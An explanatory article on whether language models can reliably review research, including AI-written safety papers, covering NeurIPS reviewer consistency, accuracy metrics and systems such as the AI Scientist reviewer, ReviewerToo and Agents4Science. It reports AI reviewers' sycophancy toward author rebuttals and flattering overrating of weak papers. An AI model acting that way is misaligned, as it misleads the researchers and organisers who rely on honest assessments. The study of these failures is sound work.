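# Language models as reviewers of AI-generated safety research

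## Why safety research needs reviewers, and how reviewers are tested

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a piece of research and returns criticisms, a score or a decision. Conferences and journals have begun to use AI reviewers because submissions are growing faster than the number of people qualified to review them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI ran one on all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track for 2026. AI reviewers might also help measure how much AI speeds up AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

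A speedup study compares how much research people or systems produce in a given time with and without AI help. Researchers often call the difference "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as the change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose giving AI research tasks to teams of humans, teams of humans with AI, and AI systems alone, then comparing the gains on safety tasks with the gains on capabilities tasks, which aim to make AI systems more powerful. They worry that if AI speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them.

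Such a study could count papers or hours, but neither is much use alone. A team that writes twelve papers with AI and four without it has tripled its output only if the twelve are, on average, as good as the four.

### Hours, self-reports and missing answers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed experienced open-source programmers on tasks for which AI was randomly allowed or disallowed. In early 2025, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second round that began in August 2025, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR (2026) distrusts the second figure, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks. A problem that METR considers less serious matters more here. Some programmers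 said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, and completion times don't measure that difference.

More powerful models can also speed up people's work without improving its quality. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that people finished consulting, data analysis and management tasks faster with more powerful models, but the graded quality of their work stayed flat. The models' unaided answers did improve with scale. A study that measured only completion time, or graded only the models' own answers, would have missed this lack of improvement in people's work.

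Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them is easier than timing them, but less reliable. One interpretability researcher, who studies what goes on inside models, estimated on the forum LessWrong that six to twelve months of better tooling, with no better models, could speed up his team's project by 3–5x over its pace of a year before. Two months later he lowered the estimate to 1.5–2x. His team had moved its experiments from toy models to real ones, which took longer to train and gave murkier results, so less of the work was the quick trial and error that AI helps with most. He also thought he had generalised too far from the work he was doing when he made the first estimate. Because an informed person's estimate can halve in two months when the experiments change, a survey of such estimates would be weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

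METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Part of the gap probably comes from tasks that people take on because AI has made them easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project didn't need. Even the lower numbers may be too high, since participants in METR's early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined the seven respondents with the most extreme claims, who answered tenfold or more on at least two of its questions about value. Public work was available for only two of them, and METR concluded that both were overstating the gain. To check their claims, someone had to review the work and judge how good it was.

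Some judgements can be checked against a ground truth, an independent answer such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy when they lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. The paper, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, contains far more fuzzy work than capabilities research does. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would take harmful actions once deployed, but cannot safely deploy it to find out. The researcher therefore measures stand-ins (honesty tests, signals from inside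 the model, experiments on weaker and safer models) and then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model. That judgement is fuzzy even when the stand-in experiments are crisp.

People can do some fuzzy tasks well. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though they would struggle to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they think alignment research has many. Other sciences have had plenty of bad judgement too, but later experiments often corrected it. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, after Michelson and Morley's measurements and Einstein's special relativity. Alignment research cannot count on the same correction, because the test that exposes a mistaken claim of safety may be the deployment of an unsafe system.

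That leaves expert judgement as the main source of a quality score, a numerical rating of how good a piece of research is. Experts are slow and expensive, and a speedup study may need hundreds of scores. An AI reviewer could supply them cheaply if its scores were close enough to those of experts. How close they need to be depends on how well the experts agree with each other.

### How far human reviewers agree

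Most of the evidence on this comes from conference peer review in machine learning. At NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, several reviewers read each submission, list its strengths and weaknesses, and score it. The 2014 scale ran from 1 ("trivial or wrong or known") to 10, with the threshold for acceptance between 5 and 6. The authors then reply to the reviews. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the reply, and decides with the program chairs whether to accept the paper.

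Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, tested how consistently its reviewers judged papers. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and had both independently review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Two committees drawing lots at the conference's usual acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 36%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. This suggests that a rerun with different reviewers would have replaced about half of the conference's programme, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on so few accepted papers.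 A Bayesian analysis by the two chairs puts the share that would survive a rerun between roughly 38% and 64%.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports on 882 papers that two committees each judged. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if decisions were random, and 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. The level of agreement had hardly changed in seven years, although the conference had grown enormously.

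Why so little agreement? Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to about 6,000 review scores from 2014. It splits the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* into three parts:

*score = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)*

Here *f* is the part of the paper's score that all reviewers share, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and *e* is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. After the chairs corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in a typical score was opinion that the other reviewers did not share.

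NeurIPS also asked authors, who presumably know their papers best, to judge the quality of their own work. *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that co-authors disagreed with each other as well as with the reviewers, and concludes that assessing a paper may be a task with "no objectively right answer".

Agreement with humans is nonetheless the usual measure of AI reviewers, for want of a better one. It sets a low standard, since a second human committee would reject half of the papers that the first accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted papers by counting the references would agree perfectly without learning anything about the research. In a field where human judgement has systematic flaws, an AI reviewer could agree closely with experts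 by sharing their mistakes.

### Three different jobs

"Reviewing" covers at least three jobs: predicting what a committee will decide, ranking work by quality, and finding faults in it. Developers often test an AI reviewer on one of these jobs, and readers then assume it can do the others.

A system could predict decisions fairly well by learning which topics and what kind of polish committees like, without checking any results. Even a reviewer who predicts decisions without this shortcut may rank papers poorly. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citations seven years later and found a weak correlation among the rejected papers (0.22) and almost none among the accepted ones (0.05). Citations are a crude measure of worth, but the pattern suggests that reviewers are better at screening out weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Of the numbers on the review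 form, the reviewer's stated confidence best predicted an accepted paper's citations (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects how clear the paper's writing was.

Finding faults is another separate skill. Kim and colleagues point out that two reviews can make the same recommendation but name entirely different problems, and that two AI reviewers can look equally competent overall when one exaggerates trivial problems and the other misses flaws that any specialist would catch. A reviewer might also list ten real faults without knowing which is serious enough to invalidate the paper.

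A speedup study mostly needs reviewers that can rank work by quality, because it compares the quality of work done with and without AI. It also needs them to find faults, because one unnoticed error can make a high-scoring result worthless. Predicting a conference's decision is the least useful ability for such a study. But Kim and colleagues note that earlier tests of AI reviewers have mostly measured whether their overall scores and decisions match those of humans.

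### The measures

Four measures recur in those tests. Two apply to yes-or-no decisions and two to scores.

Plain accuracy, the share of decisions that a reviewer gets right, is misleading when most papers are rejected. If a conference rejects 77% of submissions, a program that rejects everything is 77% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers. The program that rejects everything scores 0% on accepted papers and 100% on rejected ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from coin flips.

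The F1 score combines precision (the share of papers passed by the reviewer that were good) with recall (the share of good papers that the reviewer passed). It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Researchers also use it for fault-finding, with flagged errors in place of passed papers.

A reviewer that passes 60% of good papers and 22% of the rest correctly rejects 78% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 60% and 78%, or 0.69, whatever the mix of papers. Its precision and F1, however, depend on the mix. If 300 of 1,000 papers are good, it passes 180 of them and 154 of the other 700, so its precision is 180/334, or 0.54, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is 0.57. If 500 are good, it passes 300 of them and 110 of the others, so its precision rises to 0.73 and its F1 to 0.66, even though the reviewer is no better.

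| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | F1 with 300 good papers in 1,000 | F1 with 500 good papers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 60% of good papers and 22% of the rest | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Passes every paper | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

On the evenly mixed set, the reviewer that waves everything through has a slightly higher F1 than the one that can tell papers apart.

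Researchers usually compare scores with a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two judges rank the same papers. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a paper's two ranks and *n* is the number of papers. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1. If an AI reviewer ranks five papers as a human does, except that it swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

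Mean absolute error is the average distance between the AI reviewer's score and the human one, in points on the scale. It can lead to a very different conclusion about a reviewer than rank correlation does. Suppose humans give three papers 4, 6 and 8. An AI reviewer that gives them 6, 8 and 10 ranks them correctly but has a mean absolute error of 2. Another that gives every paper a 6 has a lower error, 1.33, even though it doesn't distinguish between the papers.

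The NeurIPS experiments provide human baselines for some of these measures. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021 (correlations of the scores, not the ranks). These figures also imply a noise ceiling, which is the highest agreement a perfect judge could reach with noisy human ratings. If each committee's average is a shared view of the paper plus independent noise of equal size, a judge who knew the shared view exactly would correlate with either committee at the square root of the correlation between the committees, or 0.74 for 2014 and 0.77 for 2021. An AI reviewer that correlates at 0.6 with one committee's scores is therefore closer to the limit than a comparison with a correlation of 1 would suggest.

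To score decisions, one can treat one committee's decisions as the truth and the other committee as the reviewer under test. Balanced accuracy is then about 0.67 in both years, and F1 is 0.51 in 2014 and 0.49 in 2021. Published evaluations of AI reviewers, including the one for the reviewer in the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers by itself, compare their results with the 2021 figures. A difference in the share of good papers between test sets does not by itself distort a comparison of balanced accuracy, but it can decide a comparison of F1. On a set in which half the papers are good, deciding by coin flip gives an F1 of 0.50, which is higher than the committee's 0.49 in 2021.

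## How an AI reviewer turns a paper into a score

The AI Scientist can write papers faster than people can read them, so its developers built an AI reviewer to grade them. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the system with researchers at Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Toronto. They used the reviewer to compare papers the system wrote using older language models with papers it wrote using newer ones. A speedup study would need a reviewer to make a similar comparison.

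*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described the first version of the AI reviewer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presented a revised version. A longer edition with the same title (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompts and statistical tests.

### From PDF to decision

A program first extracts the raw text from the paper's PDF, leaving out the figures. The text goes into a prompt that tells a language model to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine-learning venue. The prompt also contains the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and review form. The model fills in the form by summarising the paper, listing strengths, weaknesses, questions and limitations, and scoring soundness, presentation and contribution. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence rating, and a recommendation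 to accept or reject the paper.

The program runs this prompt five times. The reviews differ only because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The program then prompts the same model to act as area chair and merge the five reviews into one, with instructions to be "critical and cautious" and to look for consensus. The published version of the area-chair prompt contains the reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so the area chair cannot catch an error that all five reviews missed.

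In 2024, the program turned the merged review into a decision by accepting papers with an overall score of at least 6, roughly the average for accepted papers. It used this threshold because the models' own recommendations were badly skewed. Lu and colleagues tested them on 500 papers from the 2022 round of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of those that ICLR had rejected. With the threshold at 6, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 0.59, even with the higher threshold of 8 that it needed. Each review cost $0.25 to $0.50.

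The 2026 version replaces GPT-4o with o4-mini, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It omits the example review in the 2024 prompts and the five rounds in which they had the model criticise and revise its own draft. The area-chair model now makes the final decision.

The developers chose this setup after comparing thirteen variants. It had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.77, but the margins of error were about 0.12 either way. Merging three reviews gave a worse result (0.66) than using one (0.72), which would be surprising unless most of the differences were noise. The highest of thirteen noisy results tends to be inflated by luck, and the same setup scored 0.69 on the larger set of papers the developers used for validation.

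### Does it match human reviewers?

Sakana AI announced that the reviewer "matches human performance". The developers tested this by comparing its decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and on a second set from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. The human figures come from the second committee in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The share of accepted papers in the table is derived from the counts and baselines that Yamada and colleagues report.

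| Reviewer and papers | Share accepted by the conference | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Rejected papers it passed | Accepted papers it turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 27% | 0.66 | 0.49 | 17% | 52% |
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 35% | 0.69 | 0.62 | 45% | 17% |
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 44% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 result is the safer one to rely on. Balanced accuracy is three points higher on the older papers, perhaps because o4-mini had met some of those papers or decisions in training, though a gap that small could also be chance. (The committee's figure is 0.66 here, not 0.67, because Yamada and colleagues left out withdrawn papers.)

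The AI reviewer's F1 is higher than the committee's on both ICLR sets, and a statistical test puts both leads well beyond chance. But the ICLR sets contain a larger share of accepted papers than the NeurIPS set, which by itself raises F1. Accepting every paper in the 2025 set would give an F1 of 0.61. If the AI reviewer made errors at the same rates on a set with 27% accepted papers, its F1 would be about 0.54 using the 2017–2024 rates or 0.51 using the 2025 rates, only a little above the committee's 0.49. Yamada and colleagues also say that the different pools of papers could explain the higher F1.

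Balanced accuracy gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, so the acceptance rate doesn't affect it. By this measure, the AI reviewer scored 66.0% on the 2025 set, and the committee scored 66.3%. With samples of this size, the true difference could be five or six percentage points in either direction. The two sets of papers also differ in more than their acceptance rates. ICLR's decisions may be easier or harder to predict than NeurIPS's, and nobody has run the two-committee experiment on the ICLR papers.

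The AI reviewer and the human committee also make opposite kinds of error, despite their equal balanced accuracy. The committee was strict and rejected half of the papers that the other committee had accepted. The AI reviewer is lenient. Given 1,000 papers of which 270 deserve acceptance, it would pass about 600 at its 2025 error rates, while the committee would pass about 250. This leniency is acceptable in a study that only ranks papers, but it would make a count of "papers good enough to publish" far too high.

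A second committee is a fairly easy standard to match, because its own noise keeps it well below the noise ceiling. Merging five reviews should already remove much of the AI reviewer's random variation, yet the merged review only matches the committee. Some of the AI reviewer's remaining errors are therefore probably systematic.

A similar problem affects a claim about scores in the 2024 paper. Lu and colleagues found that the AI reviewer's score correlated at 0.18 with the average human score for a paper, while two individual human reviewers correlated at only 0.14. They concluded that the AI reviewer was closer to the average reviewer than human reviewers were to each other. But an average is less noisy than a single score, so anyone's correlation with it will be higher. If two reviewers correlate at *r*, one reviewer should correlate with the average of *k* others at

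*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.14 and three reviewers in the average, this comes to about 0.21. Another human would probably have done slightly better than the AI reviewer.

All of these tests used papers written by people, but the AI Scientist's developers mainly use the reviewer on papers written by AI, for which there is much less evidence. In 2024 the developers read some of the generated papers themselves and thought that those written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the best and those written with GPT-4o second, which matched the AI reviewer's order. They later submitted three generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, where human reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold. The AI reviewer at first rated all three below the standard of a main conference. After the developers told it to apply workshop standards, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had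 scored above the threshold, though a random pick would have matched them one time in three.

### Two other designs

The AI Scientist's reviewer works only from the paper and what its model learned in training. Paperreview.ai, a free Stanford service that gives authors feedback on their papers, adds a literature search. According to Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview*, the service converts the PDF to structured text, then writes queries about the paper's benchmarks, problem and techniques to search the preprint server arXiv for related papers. It picks the most relevant from their titles and abstracts. For each of these, a model chooses whether to rely on the abstract or download the full paper and summarise the relevant parts. The review then draws on the submission and the summaries.

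The service also arrives at a score differently. The model never gives an overall score. It rates the paper on seven dimensions: originality, importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the community, and how well the paper places itself in earlier work. A linear regression combines the seven ratings *s* into a final score:

*score = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇*

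Jiang and Ng chose the weights *w* that best reproduced the scores human reviewers had given 150 papers at ICLR 2025, then tested the formula on 147 others. Its scores correlated at 0.42 with a human reviewer's, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Jiang and Ng think this suggests the system is approaching human level. With only 147 papers, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.55.

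Jiang and Ng also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. It was 0.75 for the AI reviewer and 0.84 for one human reviewer. They point out that the comparison favours the human, whose score helped decide which papers the conference accepted. The website shows the score only to authors who plan to submit to ICLR, presumably because the weights reflect what ICLR's reviewers value.

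*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) simulates a whole programme committee. It gives one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, about a dozen personas, each a prompt describing a type of reviewer. The "theorist" focuses on formal argument, the "empiricist" on experiments and the "pedagogical" reviewer on clear explanation, while others lean towards accepting or rejecting. Each persona reads the paper, and optionally a summary of related literature, and must support every judgement with a passage from one or the other. If any judgement lacks support, the system runs the persona again. A model playing the author then replies to the reviews. Finally, a metareviewer, the equivalent of an area chair, checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and the literature, discards those without support, and weighs the rest.

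On 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, the full panel with its metareviewer predicted the conference's decision 81.8% of the time, while the average human reviewer's recommendation matched it 83.9% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the AI Scientist's 66%, mainly because of how Sahu and colleagues chose the papers. They included all 593 papers accepted as orals or spotlights, but only 300 of the 3,115 other accepted papers. Orals and spotlights therefore make up two thirds of the accepted papers in the sample, compared with 16% at the conference. Nearly half of the papers counted as rejected were withdrawn submissions. Orals, spotlights and withdrawn papers are probably easier to classify than the borderline cases that divide real committees. As in Stanford's test, the human figure has an advantage because the reviewers' recommendations fed into the decision.

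The comparisons within ReviewerToo are more useful, and they suggest that how a system merges its reviews can matter as much as which persona wrote them. The best single persona, the theorist, reached 71.9%. A majority vote of all the personas reached 75.1%, and the metareviewer added almost seven points to that. Averaging the personas' recommendations gave 64.8%, worse than several of the personas alone.

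The author's reply made decisions worse. After reading it, the theorist persona recognised more of the accepted papers (88%, up from 76%) but fewer of the rejected ones (45%, down from 68%). The paper labels these figures as error rates, but they fit its other results only as shares of correct decisions. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a tendency of language models to give way to the person they are answering. The personas seem to have treated almost any reply as a reason to accept.

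### Which errors each choice can reduce

Cortes and Lawrence's model of human scores needs only a small change to describe an AI reviewer. When the reviewer scores paper *i* for the *k*-th time, the result is

*score = f(i) + b + d(i) + e(i, k)*

As before, *f* is the quality that human reviewers agree on, and *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general. The new term *d* is an error specific to the paper that recurs in every run, such as extra credit for a polished introduction. The last term, *e*, is random variation between runs.

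An **ensemble** averages *K* independent runs, which divides the variance of *e* by *K* but leaves *b* and *d* unchanged. If *d* and *e* each have a variance of 0.5, five runs reduce the total variance from 1.0 to 0.6, and a hundred runs would reduce it only to 0.505. This fits what Lu and colleagues saw in 2024, when merging five reviews made the results steadier but not noticeably more accurate. Close agreement between the five reviews is not evidence that they are right, since they may share the same mistake.

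Personas are meant to make *d* vary too, so that some of it cancels out. A theorist and an empiricist may miss different things, and the gain from ReviewerToo's majority vote suggests that they do to some extent. But every persona runs on the same model. If that model lacks the information that a method was published two years ago, changing the persona won't supply it. Reviewers built on different models might share fewer errors, although models trained on similar text may still have many in common.

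**Rubrics** can reduce errors about what to judge. Without one, a model might reward ambition in one paper and tidy formatting in the next. But rubrics can also hurt performance. In ReviewerToo, ICLR's guidelines raised the theorist reviewer's F1 from 67.4 to 69.9, but lowered the pedagogical reviewer's from 75.5 to 70.5 and the empiricist's from 69.1 to 64.8. These results contradict Sahu and colleagues' own claim that removing the guidelines systematically hurts performance.

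**Examples** of finished reviews show a model how people use the scale and how much detail they expect. In 2024, adding one example raised accuracy by about two percentage points. With o4-mini, the effect was too small to detect. Balanced accuracy was 0.72 with no example, 0.73 with one and 0.68 with two. A single example can also introduce a bias if the model copies that review's severity.

**Literature search** targets one kind of *d*, the credit a reviewer gives for novelty when the idea is old. Search matters most for work published after the model's training data ends. Its effect on decisions in ReviewerToo was mixed. With the guidelines already in the prompt, adding search raised the empiricist reviewer's F1 from 64.8 to 70.7 and the theorist's from 69.9 to 71.9, but lowered the pedagogical reviewer's from 70.5 to 68.2. Search also helps only if it can find the relevant work. Jiang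 and Ng expect their reviewer to do worse in fields whose researchers don't post papers on arXiv. AI safety researchers publish some work in blog posts and forum discussions, which a search limited to arXiv would miss.

**Access to code and logs** could expose errors that are invisible in a finished paper, but none of these three systems provides it. Yamada and colleagues left the logs out on purpose, for a fair comparison with human reviewers, who usually see only the paper. One of the AI Scientist's early papers, which proposed a change to a diffusion model (a model that generates data by removing noise), contained two errors that code and logs might have exposed. The paper listed V100 processors, but the experiments had run on H100s, and a layer meant to enlarge the input in effect left it the same size. The AI reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it, citing thin theory, heavy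 computing requirements and too few datasets. It asked for more detail about the enlarging step but did not identify the flaw.

The reviewer would not have needed them to catch another mistake in the same paper, which described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". Both numbers were in the text, but the review doesn't mention them.

**Calibration** adjusts *b*, the reviewer's general generosity, with a threshold or a line in the prompt. When the developers told o4-mini to accept papers if in doubt, it passed 88% of the rejected papers and turned down none of the accepted ones. When they told it to reject if in doubt, it passed 18% of the rejected papers and turned down 41% of the accepted ones, close to the human committee's pattern of errors. Its balanced accuracy with the second instruction was 0.73, almost the same as with no instruction. A single sentence can make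 an AI reviewer look lenient or strict without improving its ability to tell good papers from bad.

Stanford's regression can also change the order of papers, because it gives the seven dimensions different weights, but it tends to pull scores towards the middle of the scale. Developers can instead fine-tune the model itself on expert ratings. Both methods fit the reviewer to one group's judgements, including that group's mistakes.

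Researchers also have to redo the calibration whenever the reviewer changes. In 2024, the AI reviewer gave the diffusion-model papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 3.82 and a maximum of 6. Based on such scores, Lu and colleagues wrote that the AI Scientist could produce papers above the acceptance threshold of a top conference. In the 2026 results, what appear to be the same papers average 2.97, with a maximum of 4. Papers written with three other models dropped by 0.7 to 1.0 points on average. The four models stayed in the same order, but the drop was several times larger than the gap between the best two. If researchers measuring speedup scored AI-assisted papers with one version of a reviewer and unassisted papers with another, they could easily mistake such a shift for a difference in quality.

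## Agreement with human scores and decisions

In October 2025, an online conference called Agents4Science took only papers whose first author was an AI system, and used AI reviewers to choose which of them human experts would read. Most journals and conferences forbid both practices, which makes it hard to study how well AI systems write or review papers. Unlike tests on ICLR papers, the conference provides scores from both AI reviewers and human experts for the same AI-written papers.

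### A conference with AI reviewers

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers, reports that Agents4Science received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed the other 253 and scored them from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

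Before the conference, they tested the AI reviewers on anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025, repeatedly revising the instructions to raise the correlation between the AI scores and the average human scores. All three models received the same final prompt. Tuning a prompt for correlation improves how a reviewer ranks papers but does not control how generously it scores them, and the three models ended up with very different standards.

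| AI reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Mean absolute difference from the human expert, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's difference of 2.73 is large on a scale where two scores can be at most 5 apart. It also suggests an upper limit on the experts' average score, which the organisers don't report. If Gemini almost always scored a paper at least as high as the expert did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, because the highest possible score is 6. Every paper had an AI average of 4.0 or more, so the experts' scores were probably at least 0.7 points lower on average than the AI reviewers'.

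In one review, Gemini called a paper on human-like text generation "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The paper's human reviewer suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that it presented only the favourable results. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, another human reviewer, the Stanford astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, said the papers she read were technically correct "but they were neither interesting nor important".

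Bianchi and colleagues also compared the acceptance of papers with more and less human involvement. Papers whose authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. The organisers took this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. But only 48 papers were accepted, so 14.9% is about seven papers. A 23.3% share would have been about eleven, and chance could easily produce a shortfall of four.

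### What a small difference can hide

GPT-5's average difference of 0.91 points sounds like good agreement, but there are two reasons not to read much into it.

One is that the experts saw only papers the AI reviewers had already passed. Nobody knows how many of the 174 rejected papers an expert would have liked. The selection also distorts any measure of agreement on the other 79, an effect called range restriction. Reviewers agree most easily about papers that are obviously bad, and the first round had removed most of those. If *r* is the correlation between AI and human scores over all papers, and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of AI scores among the selected papers as a fraction of their spread over all papers, the correlation among the selected papers is

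*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

The conference kept the top 31% of papers. If the AI averages followed a bell curve, this selection would cut their spread to about 52% of the original, and a correlation of 0.6 across all papers would fall to 0.36 among the selected ones. Some papers reached the 4.0 cutoff because the AI reviewers overrated them, so experts who read only the selected papers would tend to give lower scores than the AI reviewers did, even if the AI reviewers were unbiased overall.

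The other reason is the familiar weakness of mean absolute error, which can be low even if a reviewer can't rank papers. Here are five invented papers on the conference's scale:

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Paper E | Mean absolute difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | | |
| First AI reviewer | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
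| Second AI reviewer | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2.0 | 1 |

The first AI reviewer's scores differ less from the experts' than GPT-5's did at Agents4Science, but it gives the two worst papers the same average score as the two best, and no adjustment could correct that. The second reviewer's scores differ as much as Gemini's did, but it ranks the papers perfectly, and subtracting two points from each score would correct them. Bianchi and colleagues don't report the correlation between AI and expert scores, so we can't tell from their figures which of these two reviewers GPT-5 or Gemini resembles more.

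### Do AI reviewers agree with people or with each other?

The three AI reviewers at Agents4Science correlated with each other at 0.48 on average. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviewers with human reviewers by running the conference's reviewing system, with the newer models GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. The two AI reviewers correlated with each other at 0.49. GPT-5.1 correlated with individual human reviewers at 0.26, and Claude at 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero.

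These numbers are low, but scores from two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across all ICLR 2026 papers. By that standard, GPT-5.1 predicted a human reviewer's score at least as well as another human did.

The correlation between GPT's and Claude's scores was almost three times as high as their correlations with human scores would predict. If each model picked up part of the quality that human reviewers agree on, and otherwise made independent errors, the correlation between the models should be the product of their correlations with humans, divided by the correlation between two humans (the division removes the noise in individual human scores). That is 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.17. So the two models seem to share a good deal that human reviewers do not, although 60 papers are too few to say exactly how much. They might be rewarding the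 same superficial features, or noticing the same real virtues that hurried humans miss, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Either way, averaging GPT and Claude would cancel less of their error than averaging two reviewers with independent opinions.

The models' generosity had also changed. GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer at Agents4Science, but GPT-5.1 gave the ICLR papers an average of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from humans. Any correction for generosity based on the Agents4Science scores would have needed redoing for the ICLR papers.

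Many supposedly human reviews at ICLR 2026 were AI-generated, which further complicates research on that conference. A detector classified 15,899 of the 75,800 official reviews, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated. An AI reviewer that agrees with the average official score is therefore partly agreeing with other AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues used the detector's labels to compare the two kinds of review on 8,015 papers that had received both. The average human score predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.82, and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.71. Part of that gap is probably because most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

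### Telling accepted papers from rejected ones

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., August 2026) tested three models on 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. It used the versions that the human reviewers had read, because authors often revise their papers in response to reviews, which leaves fewer faults for an AI reviewer to find. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score for each paper. The correlations for the two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, were −0.01 and 0.13.

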